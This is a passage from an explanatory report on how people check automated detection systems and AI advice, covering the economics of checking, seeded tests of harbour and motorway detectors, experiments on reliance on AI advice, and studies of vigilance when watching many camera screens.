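Suppose the output is right 95% of the time, an uncaught error costs 1,000 and a check costs 20. A check that finds 80% of errors saves 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 40 on average, so it is worth doing. A check that finds 20% of errors saves only 10, which is less than it costs. The table gives the results for other values of d, the share of errors a check finds.

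| Chance that the check finds an error (d) | Average saving when p = 0.95 | Checking pays if the output is right less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 97.5% of the time |
| 0.4 | 20 | 95% of the time |
| 0.2 | 10 | 90% of the time |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 60% of the time |
| 0.02 | 1 | Never pays |

Calibrated trust is most useful when checks work well. If d is 0.8 and the system is right 95% of the time, a person who thinks it is right 99% of the time will skip checks that are worth doing. If d is 0.05, checking isn't worthwhile whether the person thinks the system is right 95% or 70% of the time. If d is 0.02 or lower, checking is never worthwhile, even if the person thinks every output is wrong.

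As d falls towards zero, checking stops being a useful response to distrust. People can still limit their use of the system or look for other evidence about it. In this example, each unchecked output carries an expected loss of 50, so a person should use it only if it is worth at least 50 more than the next best option. Harbour managers who distrust their software might station a lifeguard at the most dangerous steps.

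Checking a machine's output takes attention away from other work. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when operators had a computer to help them, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

For a clip the guard opens, d is high, but an unflagged clip is so unlikely to contain anything that checking one at random is rarely worthwhile. For a fast decision, even a thorough check has a d of zero if it finishes too late. For the stroke predictions, d is close to zero because looking at the recording doesn't help.

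The formula treats each check separately, so it leaves out what people learn from checking about the system's general performance. That knowledge could justify some checks that wouldn't be worthwhile on their own. Guards most often check alerts, though, which can show them how often the system raises false alarms but not how often it misses something.

### A day with 200 cameras

The figures in this example are invented. The harbour software divides the footage from 200 cameras into ten-second clips. On one day, 20 clips show real events. The software detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 of the other clips.

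| | In one day |
|---|---|
| Clips | 1,728,000 |
| Real events | 20 |
| True alerts | 18 |
| False alarms | about 173 |
| All alerts | about 191 |
| Precision (share of alerts that are real) | about 9% |
| Average time between alerts | about 7.5 minutes |
| Misses | 2 |

The guards can open all 191 alerts and have a fair idea of the software's precision by the end of the day, but nobody sees the two misses.

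Now suppose a fault halves the detection rate to 45%. The software raises nine true alerts and the same 173 false alarms, so the guards get an alert about every eight minutes instead of every seven and a half. They might notice that only nine alerts were real, but that number would also have dropped if fewer people had climbed the fence that day. Checking alerts lets the guards count false alarms, but not the climbers the software missed.

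This can move trust in the wrong direction. Suppose the maker lowers the software's sensitivity, which halves the false alarms but reduces the detection rate to 80%. Precision rises to about 16% and the guards get an alert only every 14 minutes. They will probably like the new version better, although it misses four events a day instead of two.

Random checks of unflagged clips are almost useless here. A sample of 1,000 takes nearly three hours to watch and contains, on average, about 0.001 missed events, so a guard who watched a new sample every day would wait more than two years, on average, to find one. Finding no missed events in a sample also proves very little. If the software were missing 5,000 events a day, a sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

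Watching all the footage would take about 2,400 hours for each miss found, or £36,000 at £15 an hour. That is far too much to spend on catching a trespasser, but a harbour might pay it to save a child. The real cost would be higher, because tired people watching uneventful footage would overlook some of the misses too.

### Staging events to count misses

Seeded tests are much more informative than random clips. If the harbour drops a dummy into the water 100 times and the software detects 90 of the falls, its detection rate for falls of that kind is probably between about 83% and 94% (95% confidence interval). Nobody could learn that from 100 random clips. But getting an equally precise figure for each of the harbour's 200 cameras would take 20,000 staged falls.

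For ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project* (2021), testers sank dummies in four swimming pools, each with a different system of cameras and software that alerts lifeguards. They used a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017), under which a system must detect at least 80% of the dummies and sound the alarm within two seconds of a time set for each pool.

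Overall, the systems detected only 46% of the dummies within the two-second margin, but 84% within 30 seconds. Much of the difference came from alarms that sounded too early, which count as failures under the standard even though a faster alarm could help a lifeguard. One pool also had a series of performance problems, and testers had to judge by eye when a dummy had stopped moving. Allowing five seconds on either side of the set time would have brought the overall rate to the required 80%, so a detection rate should be quoted with an explanation of what counted as a detection.

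The drowning-detection systems did worse on slopes and in the corners of the pool, which the standard test leaves out. They were also less likely to detect a dummy within 30 seconds when the testers used a smaller, more lifelike one with at least ten swimmers in the water. ukactive found that false alarms distracted lifeguards and left them lacking trust in the systems.

Seeded tests measure only how well a system detects the kinds of event that people stage. ISO explains in a notice about a companion standard that systems covered by the 2017 standard are meant to sound an alarm once a body is lying still on the bottom. A system could pass and still miss someone struggling at the surface. Harbour staff who drop a dummy off a pier learn little about how well their software detects a tired swimmer.

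Staged events may also be easier to detect than real ones. The best evidence comes from airports, which use seeded tests on people rather than on software. In threat image projection, a computer adds pictures of weapons and other prohibited items to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

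Buser and colleagues compared officers' results on the projected images with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on the projected images were also more likely to find the real items, so the images are a useful test. But officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who detects 90% of the projected images should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats.

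It took about 100 projected images per officer to separate better officers from worse ones with the minimum reliability researchers recommend. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, require more images. The average detection rate rose over the four years, but it's impossible to tell from the study whether the officers had become more skilled or had just seen the same pictures too often. The same doubt would arise if a software maker trained its product on the harbour's test dummies.

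Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that 34% of projected images contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. The figure was 8% for items projected into a piece of baggage and 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray. Choosing images carefully could avoid many of these problems.

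Bainbridge warns against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Dropping a dummy into the water doesn't have this drawback. The software can still succeed, and if it fails, the guards learn something true about it.

### Other evidence of misses

A second detector can find events that the first misses. Suppose that over ten days the harbour software detects 180 real events and a separate radar detects 100, 90 of which the software also detected. This suggests that the software detects 90% of real events. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many animals live in a forest.

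The estimate works only if the two detectors fail independently. Suppose there were really 250 events, and both detectors missed 50 of them because of heavy rain. The lists would be the same, but the software's true detection rate would be 72%. A second detector also produces its own false alarms, which the guards have to check.

Real systems are rarely fully independent. On some English motorways without a hard shoulder, radar detects stopped vehicles while other sensors measure the speed and flow of traffic. *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, a 2023 report by the Office of Rail and Road, explains that the traffic sensors provide some backup because they detect the queue behind a stopped vehicle. But a car that breaks down at three in the morning may not cause a queue. The traffic sensors also suppress the radar's alerts when traffic slows to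 40 mph or below, so a falsely low speed reading could hide a correct detection by the radar.

Guards can also choose which unflagged clips to watch. Many detection programs give each clip a score and raise an alert only if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the 5,000 clips just below the threshold include one of the day's two missed events. A random 1,000 of them would contain 0.2 missed events on average, about 170 times as many as a random 1,000 from all the unflagged footage. Guards could also concentrate on foggy nights or badly lit steps. But targeted sampling depends on someone's guess about where the misses are. If the software gives a swimmer in a dark wetsuit a very low score, guards who watch only the clips just below the threshold won't find the swimmer.

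If events are common enough, people can review whole recordings instead. Reviewers tested the motorway radar against 24-hour CCTV recordings, and ORR reports that the radar detected 502 of 564 stopped-vehicle events, or 89%. However, the published figures leave some doubt about how thoroughly the reviewers searched for misses. The figures include 3,850 alerts, 3,286 of them unverified, and in every region the number of events equals the number of alerts minus the unverified ones. Those numbers would have no reason to match if the reviewers had searched all the footage independently. The reviewers did record 62 undetected events, but if they worked mainly from a list of alerts, they could have missed others, and the true detection rate could be lower than 89%.

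Overseers also need to measure detection rates regularly. *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* (Ames, 2025) reports that a third of the motorway systems tested in 2024 failed to reach the minimum detection rate. The tests covered only 12 locations because of extensive roadworks, so the result may partly reflect which systems were available to test.

Finally, the harbour can compare its alerts with incident records, such as ambulance calls, thefts and damaged fences. A recorded incident that happened in front of a camera without an alert is a miss. These records cover real events, including kinds that nobody thought to stage. But they arrive after the harm, and they leave out events such as a child climbing out of the water unaided or an intruder taking nothing. Seeded tests are the harbour's best way to estimate the detection rate, and it can use incident records to decide which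 events to include in them.

Outcome records are more important for the stroke predictions, because no one can stage a stroke or recognise a wrong prediction by looking at it. Researchers can run the software on old heart recordings from patients whose later health they already know. This avoids a five-year wait for results, but today's patients may differ from those in the old records. New patients' outcomes are also harder to interpret once doctors act on the predictions. If a patient flagged as high-risk takes preventive medicine and never has a stroke, the doctor can't tell whether the medicine worked or the prediction was wrong.

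## Experiments on trust and reliance when AI gives advice

Most experiments on trust in AI use questions that people can answer themselves, unlike the stroke predictions. Researchers choose these questions so they can compare the person's answer with the AI's and see which one the person ends up with.

In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators supervised a simulated process plant and rated how much they trusted its automatic controls. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Otherwise, trust changed little with experience.

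Kraus et al. draw on these experiments for the idea that trust links a system's properties to people's decisions about when to use it. But the results may not be robust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments. In that 2021 study, Lee and colleagues used a simulated pasteurising plant, and their data did not match the original patterns, though one failed replication can't settle which result is right.

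Newer evidence links what people say about an AI system to what they do with it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system were also more likely to follow its recommendations, with a correlation of 0.425. Their reports account for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI, so the result is compatible with cases like the students who kept using an AI they thought was terrible at maths.

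### The standard design and its scores

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this kind of design. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who agreed with the AI had taken its advice or already had the same answer.

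*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures appropriate reliance with two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

In this invented example, a harbour guard looks at 200 clips and decides whether each one shows an intruder. The guard then sees the software's verdict and decides again.

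| Guard's first answer | Software's answer | Clips | Guard right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 161 |

The guard's relative AI reliance is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and their relative self-reliance is 21 out of 30, or 70%. The 120 clips on which the guard and the software agreed at first don't affect either score.

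The guard alone was right on 140 clips and the software on 160. With the software's advice, the guard got 161 right, only one more than the software alone. The guard corrected 21 of the software's mistakes but got 20 clips wrong that the software had got right.

More generally, let b be the number of cases that only the person gets right at first, and c the number that only the AI gets right. Writing RSR for relative self-reliance and RAIR for relative AI reliance, the person with advice does better than the AI alone if

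RSR × b > (1 − RAIR) × c

A person who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would score about 50% on both measures and get about 150 clips right, halfway between the guard's 140 and the software's 160. Someone who gives way more often, but equally often to right and wrong advice, gets closer to the software's result but never beats it. Such a person's two scores always add up to 100%. Beating both the guard alone and the software alone requires a total above 100%, which takes some ability to tell good advice from bad. If a new display raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, it has changed how often people give way but not how well they judge the advice.

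Both scores depend on the person having a meaningful first answer. A cardiologist could guess which patients will have a stroke, but some guesses would be right by luck, and the cardiologist would then score higher on relative self-reliance for sticking to them. The guard has no first answer for the 196 feeds nobody has open. The scores can therefore measure how well a guard handles alerts, but not whether the guard is right to relax when there are none.

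### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

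People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time, but together they reached only 69%. In another task from the same experiment, which used pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%.

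Arithmetic explains some of this. The guard with scores of 60% and 70% makes the software's results worse when the clips only the software gets right outnumber the clips only the guard gets right by more than 1.75 to 1. The better the software, the harder it is for the guard to improve its results. Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

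These results give reason to doubt that a human check always improves accuracy, since the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. But they don't show that an organisation should remove the person whenever the AI is better on average. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because a hospital choosing a system may not know in advance which will do better on its own patients. The experiments also cover only the kinds of performance that researchers chose to measure.

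Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and shares almost no studies with the first. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35).

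The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. It falls to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, nothing in the follow-up suggests that newer AI has solved the problem. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which points to a possible improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

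Neither analysis provides much evidence about work beyond human ability. The 2024 study required a score for people working alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues note excludes tasks a person can't do without the machine.

### Showing how confident the AI is

The colleague who retyped number plates at the harbour needed a clue to which readings were wrong. A confidence score could provide one if it is higher for correct readings than for wrong ones.

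*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AI conference paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether its advice is right. The experimenters gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice presented as an AI's, and answered again. The experimenters had scripted the advice, which was right on ten puzzles, and labelled it as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was reversed, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five were labelled medium.

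| | Label fitted the advice | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the advice | +20 percentage points | +2 percentage points |
| Accepting wrong advice, compared with resisting it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting right advice, compared with accepting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

In the last two rows, a value of 1 would mean that people did both equally often. Participants who started with the right answer usually kept it, even when wrong advice was labelled as highly confident. Participants' bigger mistake was rejecting right advice because it was labelled as low-confidence.

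Participants also rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted it (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the label did not fit. A simpler explanation is that they followed the label, which helped them on one set of puzzles and misled them on the other. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from differences between the puzzles.

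Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The experiment suggests that people will be more likely to accept those errors than ones the AI marks as doubtful.

A chatbot's answer can contain many separate claims, some much less reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. They asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could also follow links and search the web.

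None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without one answered 66% of the questions correctly, and the other groups answered between 62% and 65%, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the displays did change people's behavior. Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the model on 73% of questions, compared with 67% for those who saw no display. Participants who saw scores for each step followed links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web less often.

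Checking less did no clear harm here, perhaps because many of the checks had little chance of finding an error. One participant who reported checking carefully and felt very confident got only half the answers right. Stopping such checks could save time, but a guard or doctor who lost the habit might also skip useful ones.

The results show that a more detailed display can increase agreement without improving accuracy, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because each display used a different measure of uncertainty. The word shading used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, while the single score came from prompting the model for a confidence rating. The model, GPT-4o mini, was also far behind the best systems of 2026.

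### Telling people what the AI gets wrong

Another approach is to explain a system's weaknesses before people use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a trial in which 418 UK adults looked at an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Before starting, one group received basic information and no examples. Other groups saw examples in which the AI was confident, examples in which it was unconfident, or both. The last group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

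Trust did not depend on whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst. The warning about altered images had small, inconsistent effects on how people rated individual predictions. It had no reliable effect on their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the analysis allowed for differences between people, such as how readily they trust AI.

Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from, just as the harbour guard has little to learn from misses that go undiscovered.

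The researchers gave different participants different sets of images, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. Which set a participant saw explained about 6% of the variation in ratings of trust in individual predictions, but about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated those ratings were. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that participants noticed differences in the AI's performance, but it may just reflect how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and 20 points too trusting on a set where it was right half the time. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference in performance.

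The trial also measured only attitudes. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants never had to decide whether to act on a prediction, so the trial can't show whether the warning would have made anyone see a doctor.

### Explanations

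Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would let people spot the AI's errors. This effect raises Schemmer's score for relative AI reliance and lowers the score for relative self-reliance.

Later results are mixed. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 participants, explanations that showed which features mattered most made people accept right advice more often without making them worse at resisting wrong advice, according to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples helped people switch to right advice more often than explanations based on features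 did. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that, across many experiments, explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 follow-up, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those gains could come from better judgement or from compliance, because if the AI is usually better than the person, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will improve their results.

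Mishra and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to separate trust from reliance. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the AI's separate results for the photographs and the specifications. Separately, some received written explanations.

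Showing participants the two conclusions made them more likely to follow the AI's advice when the conclusions agreed, but made no difference when they conflicted. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the experimenters had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases.

The written explanations did improve accuracy, but again by making people follow the AI more. When advice is right three times out of four, a person who follows it more often will usually do better, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

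Participants may have been applying a rule that works in many real systems, where conflict between sources signals a doubtful case and agreement justifies more confidence. The experiment deliberately removed that connection, so it shows that people respond to agreement but not that doing so usually misleads them. Their failure to respond to conflict is more worrying, because a real system's output most needs checking when sources conflict.

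An explanation is most likely to help when it gives people something to check, such as the page of a judgment where a lawyer can find a quotation. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether a person can independently verify a claim predicts reliance better than whether the AI explains itself. This makes sense because a check is more likely to succeed when an explanation makes errors easier to find. Knowing which features of a heart recording influenced a stroke prediction wouldn't help a cardiologist find errors if they can't see why those features matter.

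### Forced pauses

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested what they call cognitive forcing functions, such as requiring a person to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. These reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Papers from 2026 still cite forcing functions as one of the better remedies, and one of them, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, adds that they can improve the combined performance of people and AI.

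The finding complicates the rest of this research, because an experiment in which people answer, see advice and answer again already contains a forced pause. Most measurements of appropriate reliance therefore come from people who had to think for themselves first. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the reply hasn't done that, and may be more likely to accept a wrong answer than the people in these experiments.

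Committing to an answer first could also make people too reluctant to change it. A pause can't help people who have no way to form a view. For example, making a guard predict what the software will find on 196 feeds the guard hasn't opened would only slow the guard down.

### Delegation, over-reliance and under-reliance

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experienced trivia players who wanted to win. In two tournaments, 23 players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. The design separates the decision whether to let an AI act unsupervised from the decision whether to accept its answer after reading it. Most experiments combine these decisions or leave them out.

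In one part of each match, players and AIs raced to answer a question as someone read it aloud. A wrong answer could cost points and shut out the rest of the team. Teams could mute an AI beforehand if they expected it to do more harm than good. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. They gained 79% of what a player could have gained by knowing in advance how every AI would answer.

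Teams muted an AI later than this perfect player would have in 73% of cases, and earlier in 18%. The early mutes came almost ten questions too soon on average, in a round of 20. Gor and colleagues describe the late decisions as over-reliance and the early ones as under-reliance. But some lateness is unavoidable, because a team that can't see the future has to watch an AI fail before it has a reason to mute it.

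In the other part of the match, teams agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, while an AI chosen at random was right 59% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 78%. This is a clear exception to the average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses. It may be partly because the organisers designed the questions so that people and AIs would have different strengths.

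Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to take a right AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. They conclude that under-reliance was the more common error. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the 1.7% is a share of all the cases where a team was right at first, including those where the AIs agreed with it and so couldn't have misled it.

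Agreement also influenced these teams' answers. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer in more than 10% of cases. Confidence scores helped little because different AIs used them differently, and answers that teams chose based on confidence were right only 52% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

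Teams also improved with practice, unlike the people who rated skin-lesion predictions. The teams' error rate in the second part fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, and they got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. They had more experience of the task and found out whether answers were right as they played.

The medical questions show the opposite balance of errors, with participants accepting roughly half of the model's wrong answers and rejecting only about a tenth to a quarter of its right ones. But on a yes-or-no question, a person who ignored the AI and guessed would also agree with half of its wrong answers, so this figure doesn't show how many people the model misled.

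Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a person accepts 80% of wrong advice and rejects 6% of right advice. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases.

| AI is right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 400 | 30 |
| 75% of the time | 200 | 45 |
| 95% of the time | 40 | 57 |

Under-reliance becomes the more common error once the AI is accurate enough, even though the person behaves in the same way throughout. The AI was right half the time in the experiments with logic puzzles and medical questions, and three-quarters of the time in the one with car prices. Experimenters need many AI errors to measure how people respond to them, but these errors give people far more chances to over-rely than a more accurate system would. An organisation should therefore look separately at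 the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and at how much harm each does. Accepting 40 wrong answers could do much more harm than rejecting 57 right ones if each wrong answer means a missed intruder.

### Short sessions with known answers

These experiments are especially useful because researchers know the right answers, so they can say exactly when a person should have followed the AI. By assigning people to different displays at random, they can also show that a display caused a change in behaviour. Records from a working harbour rarely let researchers do either of these things.

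The participants and circumstances are less typical. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Sessions averaged 24 minutes in the experiment on medical questions and 34 minutes in the skin-lesion trial, where the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn an extra £1.50. Nobody's health or job depended on the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found that people recruited from online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so results from such platforms may understate what professionals would gain.

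An experiment's setting can also make people more careful than usual. Villavicencio and colleagues put a search panel and links beside each medical answer, which they suggest may have encouraged participants to check. Someone who has to read 40 answers in a morning might not check them.

A short session can measure a person's first reactions to a display and, with feedback, some early learning. It can't show whether a guard who checked every alert in the first week still does so after a year in which the software has almost always been right. Rare errors are especially hard to study in short sessions. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, researchers would need about 10,000 cases to see how one person responds to ten errors, which would take about 167 hours at one case a minute.

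## Experiments on people watching many screens

A guard may watch a quiet harbour for hours before anything happens, while a participant in an advice experiment never waits long for the next question. Psychologists have studied long watches since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals during them.

### Time on watch

In Mackworth's test, a pointer moved around a blank clock face one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants had to press a key whenever they noticed a double jump. Each half-hour contained about 1,800 movements and only 12 double jumps, at irregular intervals of 45 seconds to ten minutes. The test lasted two hours.

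In the results he published in 1948, participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this kind of decline the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline came between the first and second half-hours, and participants still caught more than 70% of the jumps in the last.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call halfway through, urging participants to do better, restored their performance for a while. Telling them immediately whether they had caught or missed each jump largely prevented the decline, but the harbour guard gets no such feedback on misses.

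Researchers disagree about how soon the decline starts. Donald's thesis on CCTV operators, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, says that most studies over 60 years put it at 20 to 35 minutes. *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a review of 12 studies of work such as air traffic control and lifeguarding, puts it at 5 to 15 minutes. The review describes the effects as substantial because time on watch often accounted for more than 70% of the variation left after allowing for other factors. But a small decline in nearly everyone can produce a percentage that high, so it doesn't measure how many more events people missed.

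Camera footage is more varied than a clock face, and people who watch it for a living may have learned to cope. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) compared novices with two groups of working operators, classed as generalists and specialists. The 73 participants, 42 of them operators, watched a 90-minute video based on security footage from heavy industry and looked for suspicious behaviour.

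They detected only half of it and raised many false alarms. Detection fell over time among the novices and the generalists. The specialists kept up their performance for the first hour and then improved. Experience could explain this, but people who are good at watching may also be more likely to become specialists and stay in the job.

The average also doesn't show how each person's attention varies. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which also reports on 73 people watching a 90-minute industrial video, describes them as drifting in and out of the task, each in their own way. A guard may miss an event that occurs while they are drifting, even if their attention recovers a minute later.

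### How many pictures one person can follow

Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested a different limit in 1988. They showed people ten identical crosses on a screen and marked one to five of them as targets by flashing them. All ten then moved about at random for several seconds, so participants could identify the targets only by following them. Finally, something flashed on the screen, and participants had to respond if the flash was on a target.

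People were almost always right with one target and right about 87% of the time with five. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that someone who moved their attention from one cross to the next would have done much worse, so they concluded that people can follow a few objects at once. Researchers later found that the limit depends on speed. In 2007, George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported that people could track up to eight objects if the objects moved slowly enough.

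A guard's job is harder in one respect, because nobody points out in advance who will climb the fence. In *How Effective is Human Visual Surveillance Performance?*, Sulman, Sanocki and colleagues (2008) tested people on a task closer to the guard's. They divided a computer monitor into four or nine cells, each with two to four moving objects and a small forbidden square in the middle. Participants had to signal whenever an object entered a square. They missed 20% of these events with four cells and 60% with nine, and they also did worse when events came close together.

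With nine cells, participants had between 18 and 36 objects to watch, far more than anyone in the tracking experiments could follow. They could only look from cell to cell, and could miss what happened in the others.

The best-known experiment with television pictures is Tickner and Poulton's *Monitoring up to 16 synthetic television pictures showing a great deal of movement* (1973). Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, in *Looking for trouble* (2013), describe the task as detecting suspicious events on prison cameras. Participants detected 83% of the events with four pictures, 84% with nine and 64% with 16.

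The detection rate alone can mislead anyone deciding how many pictures to give a guard, because more pictures also show more events. The last column of the table assumes that each picture shows ten events and that the detection rates stay the same.

| Experiment | Pictures | Events detected | Number detected if each picture shows ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickner and Poulton | 4 | 83% | 33 of 40 |
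| Tickner and Poulton | 9 | 84% | 76 of 90 |
| Tickner and Poulton | 16 | 64% | 102 of 160 |
| Sulman and colleagues | 4 | 80% | 32 of 40 |
| Sulman and colleagues | 9 | 40% | 36 of 90 |

By Tickner and Poulton's figures, a guard watching 16 pictures misses a larger share of events than a guard watching nine, but catches more events in total. By Sulman and colleagues' figures, going from four pictures to nine barely increases the number of events caught. In Sulman and colleagues' experiment, the objects moved constantly and any of them could enter a square at any moment, which may be why nine cells were so much harder to watch than nine television pictures.

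At the harbour, a guard with 16 live feeds and no software would see feeds from 8% of the 200 cameras. Catching 64% of the events on those feeds would mean catching about 5% of all events in the harbour. Even a guard who never tired would miss the other 95%, nearly all of them because the feed wasn't on the screen. Limited coverage therefore causes many more misses than the vigilance decrement.

Based on the same figures, a team of 23 guards watching up to nine feeds each could cover all 200 cameras and might detect 84% of events, at least early in a watch. This would take 69 eight-hour shifts a day, compared with 600 if each guard watched one feed.

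Operators seem to know their limits. In interviews that Stainer and colleagues cite, half the operators felt comfortable watching no more than four screens, and 82% were confident only with 16 or fewer.

People can also miss something on a feed they are watching. Näsholm et al. (2014) asked 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians to monitor camera footage in which something unexpected appeared. Although it was easy to see and stayed in view, 66% of participants failed to report it afterwards. They missed it more often when it was unrelated to their task (79%) than when it was related (55%). The infantry personnel, who had experience of similar duties but were not career camera operators, did no better than the civilians. A harbour guard watching for thieves could therefore overlook a child in the water on the same feed.

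### The claim that attention falls by 95% in 20 minutes

Writers on camera software often say that a person watching a single monitor for 20 minutes loses 95% of the attention needed to notice important events. Some add that a second monitor halves the remaining attention. They commonly cite a guide to security technology for schools by Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

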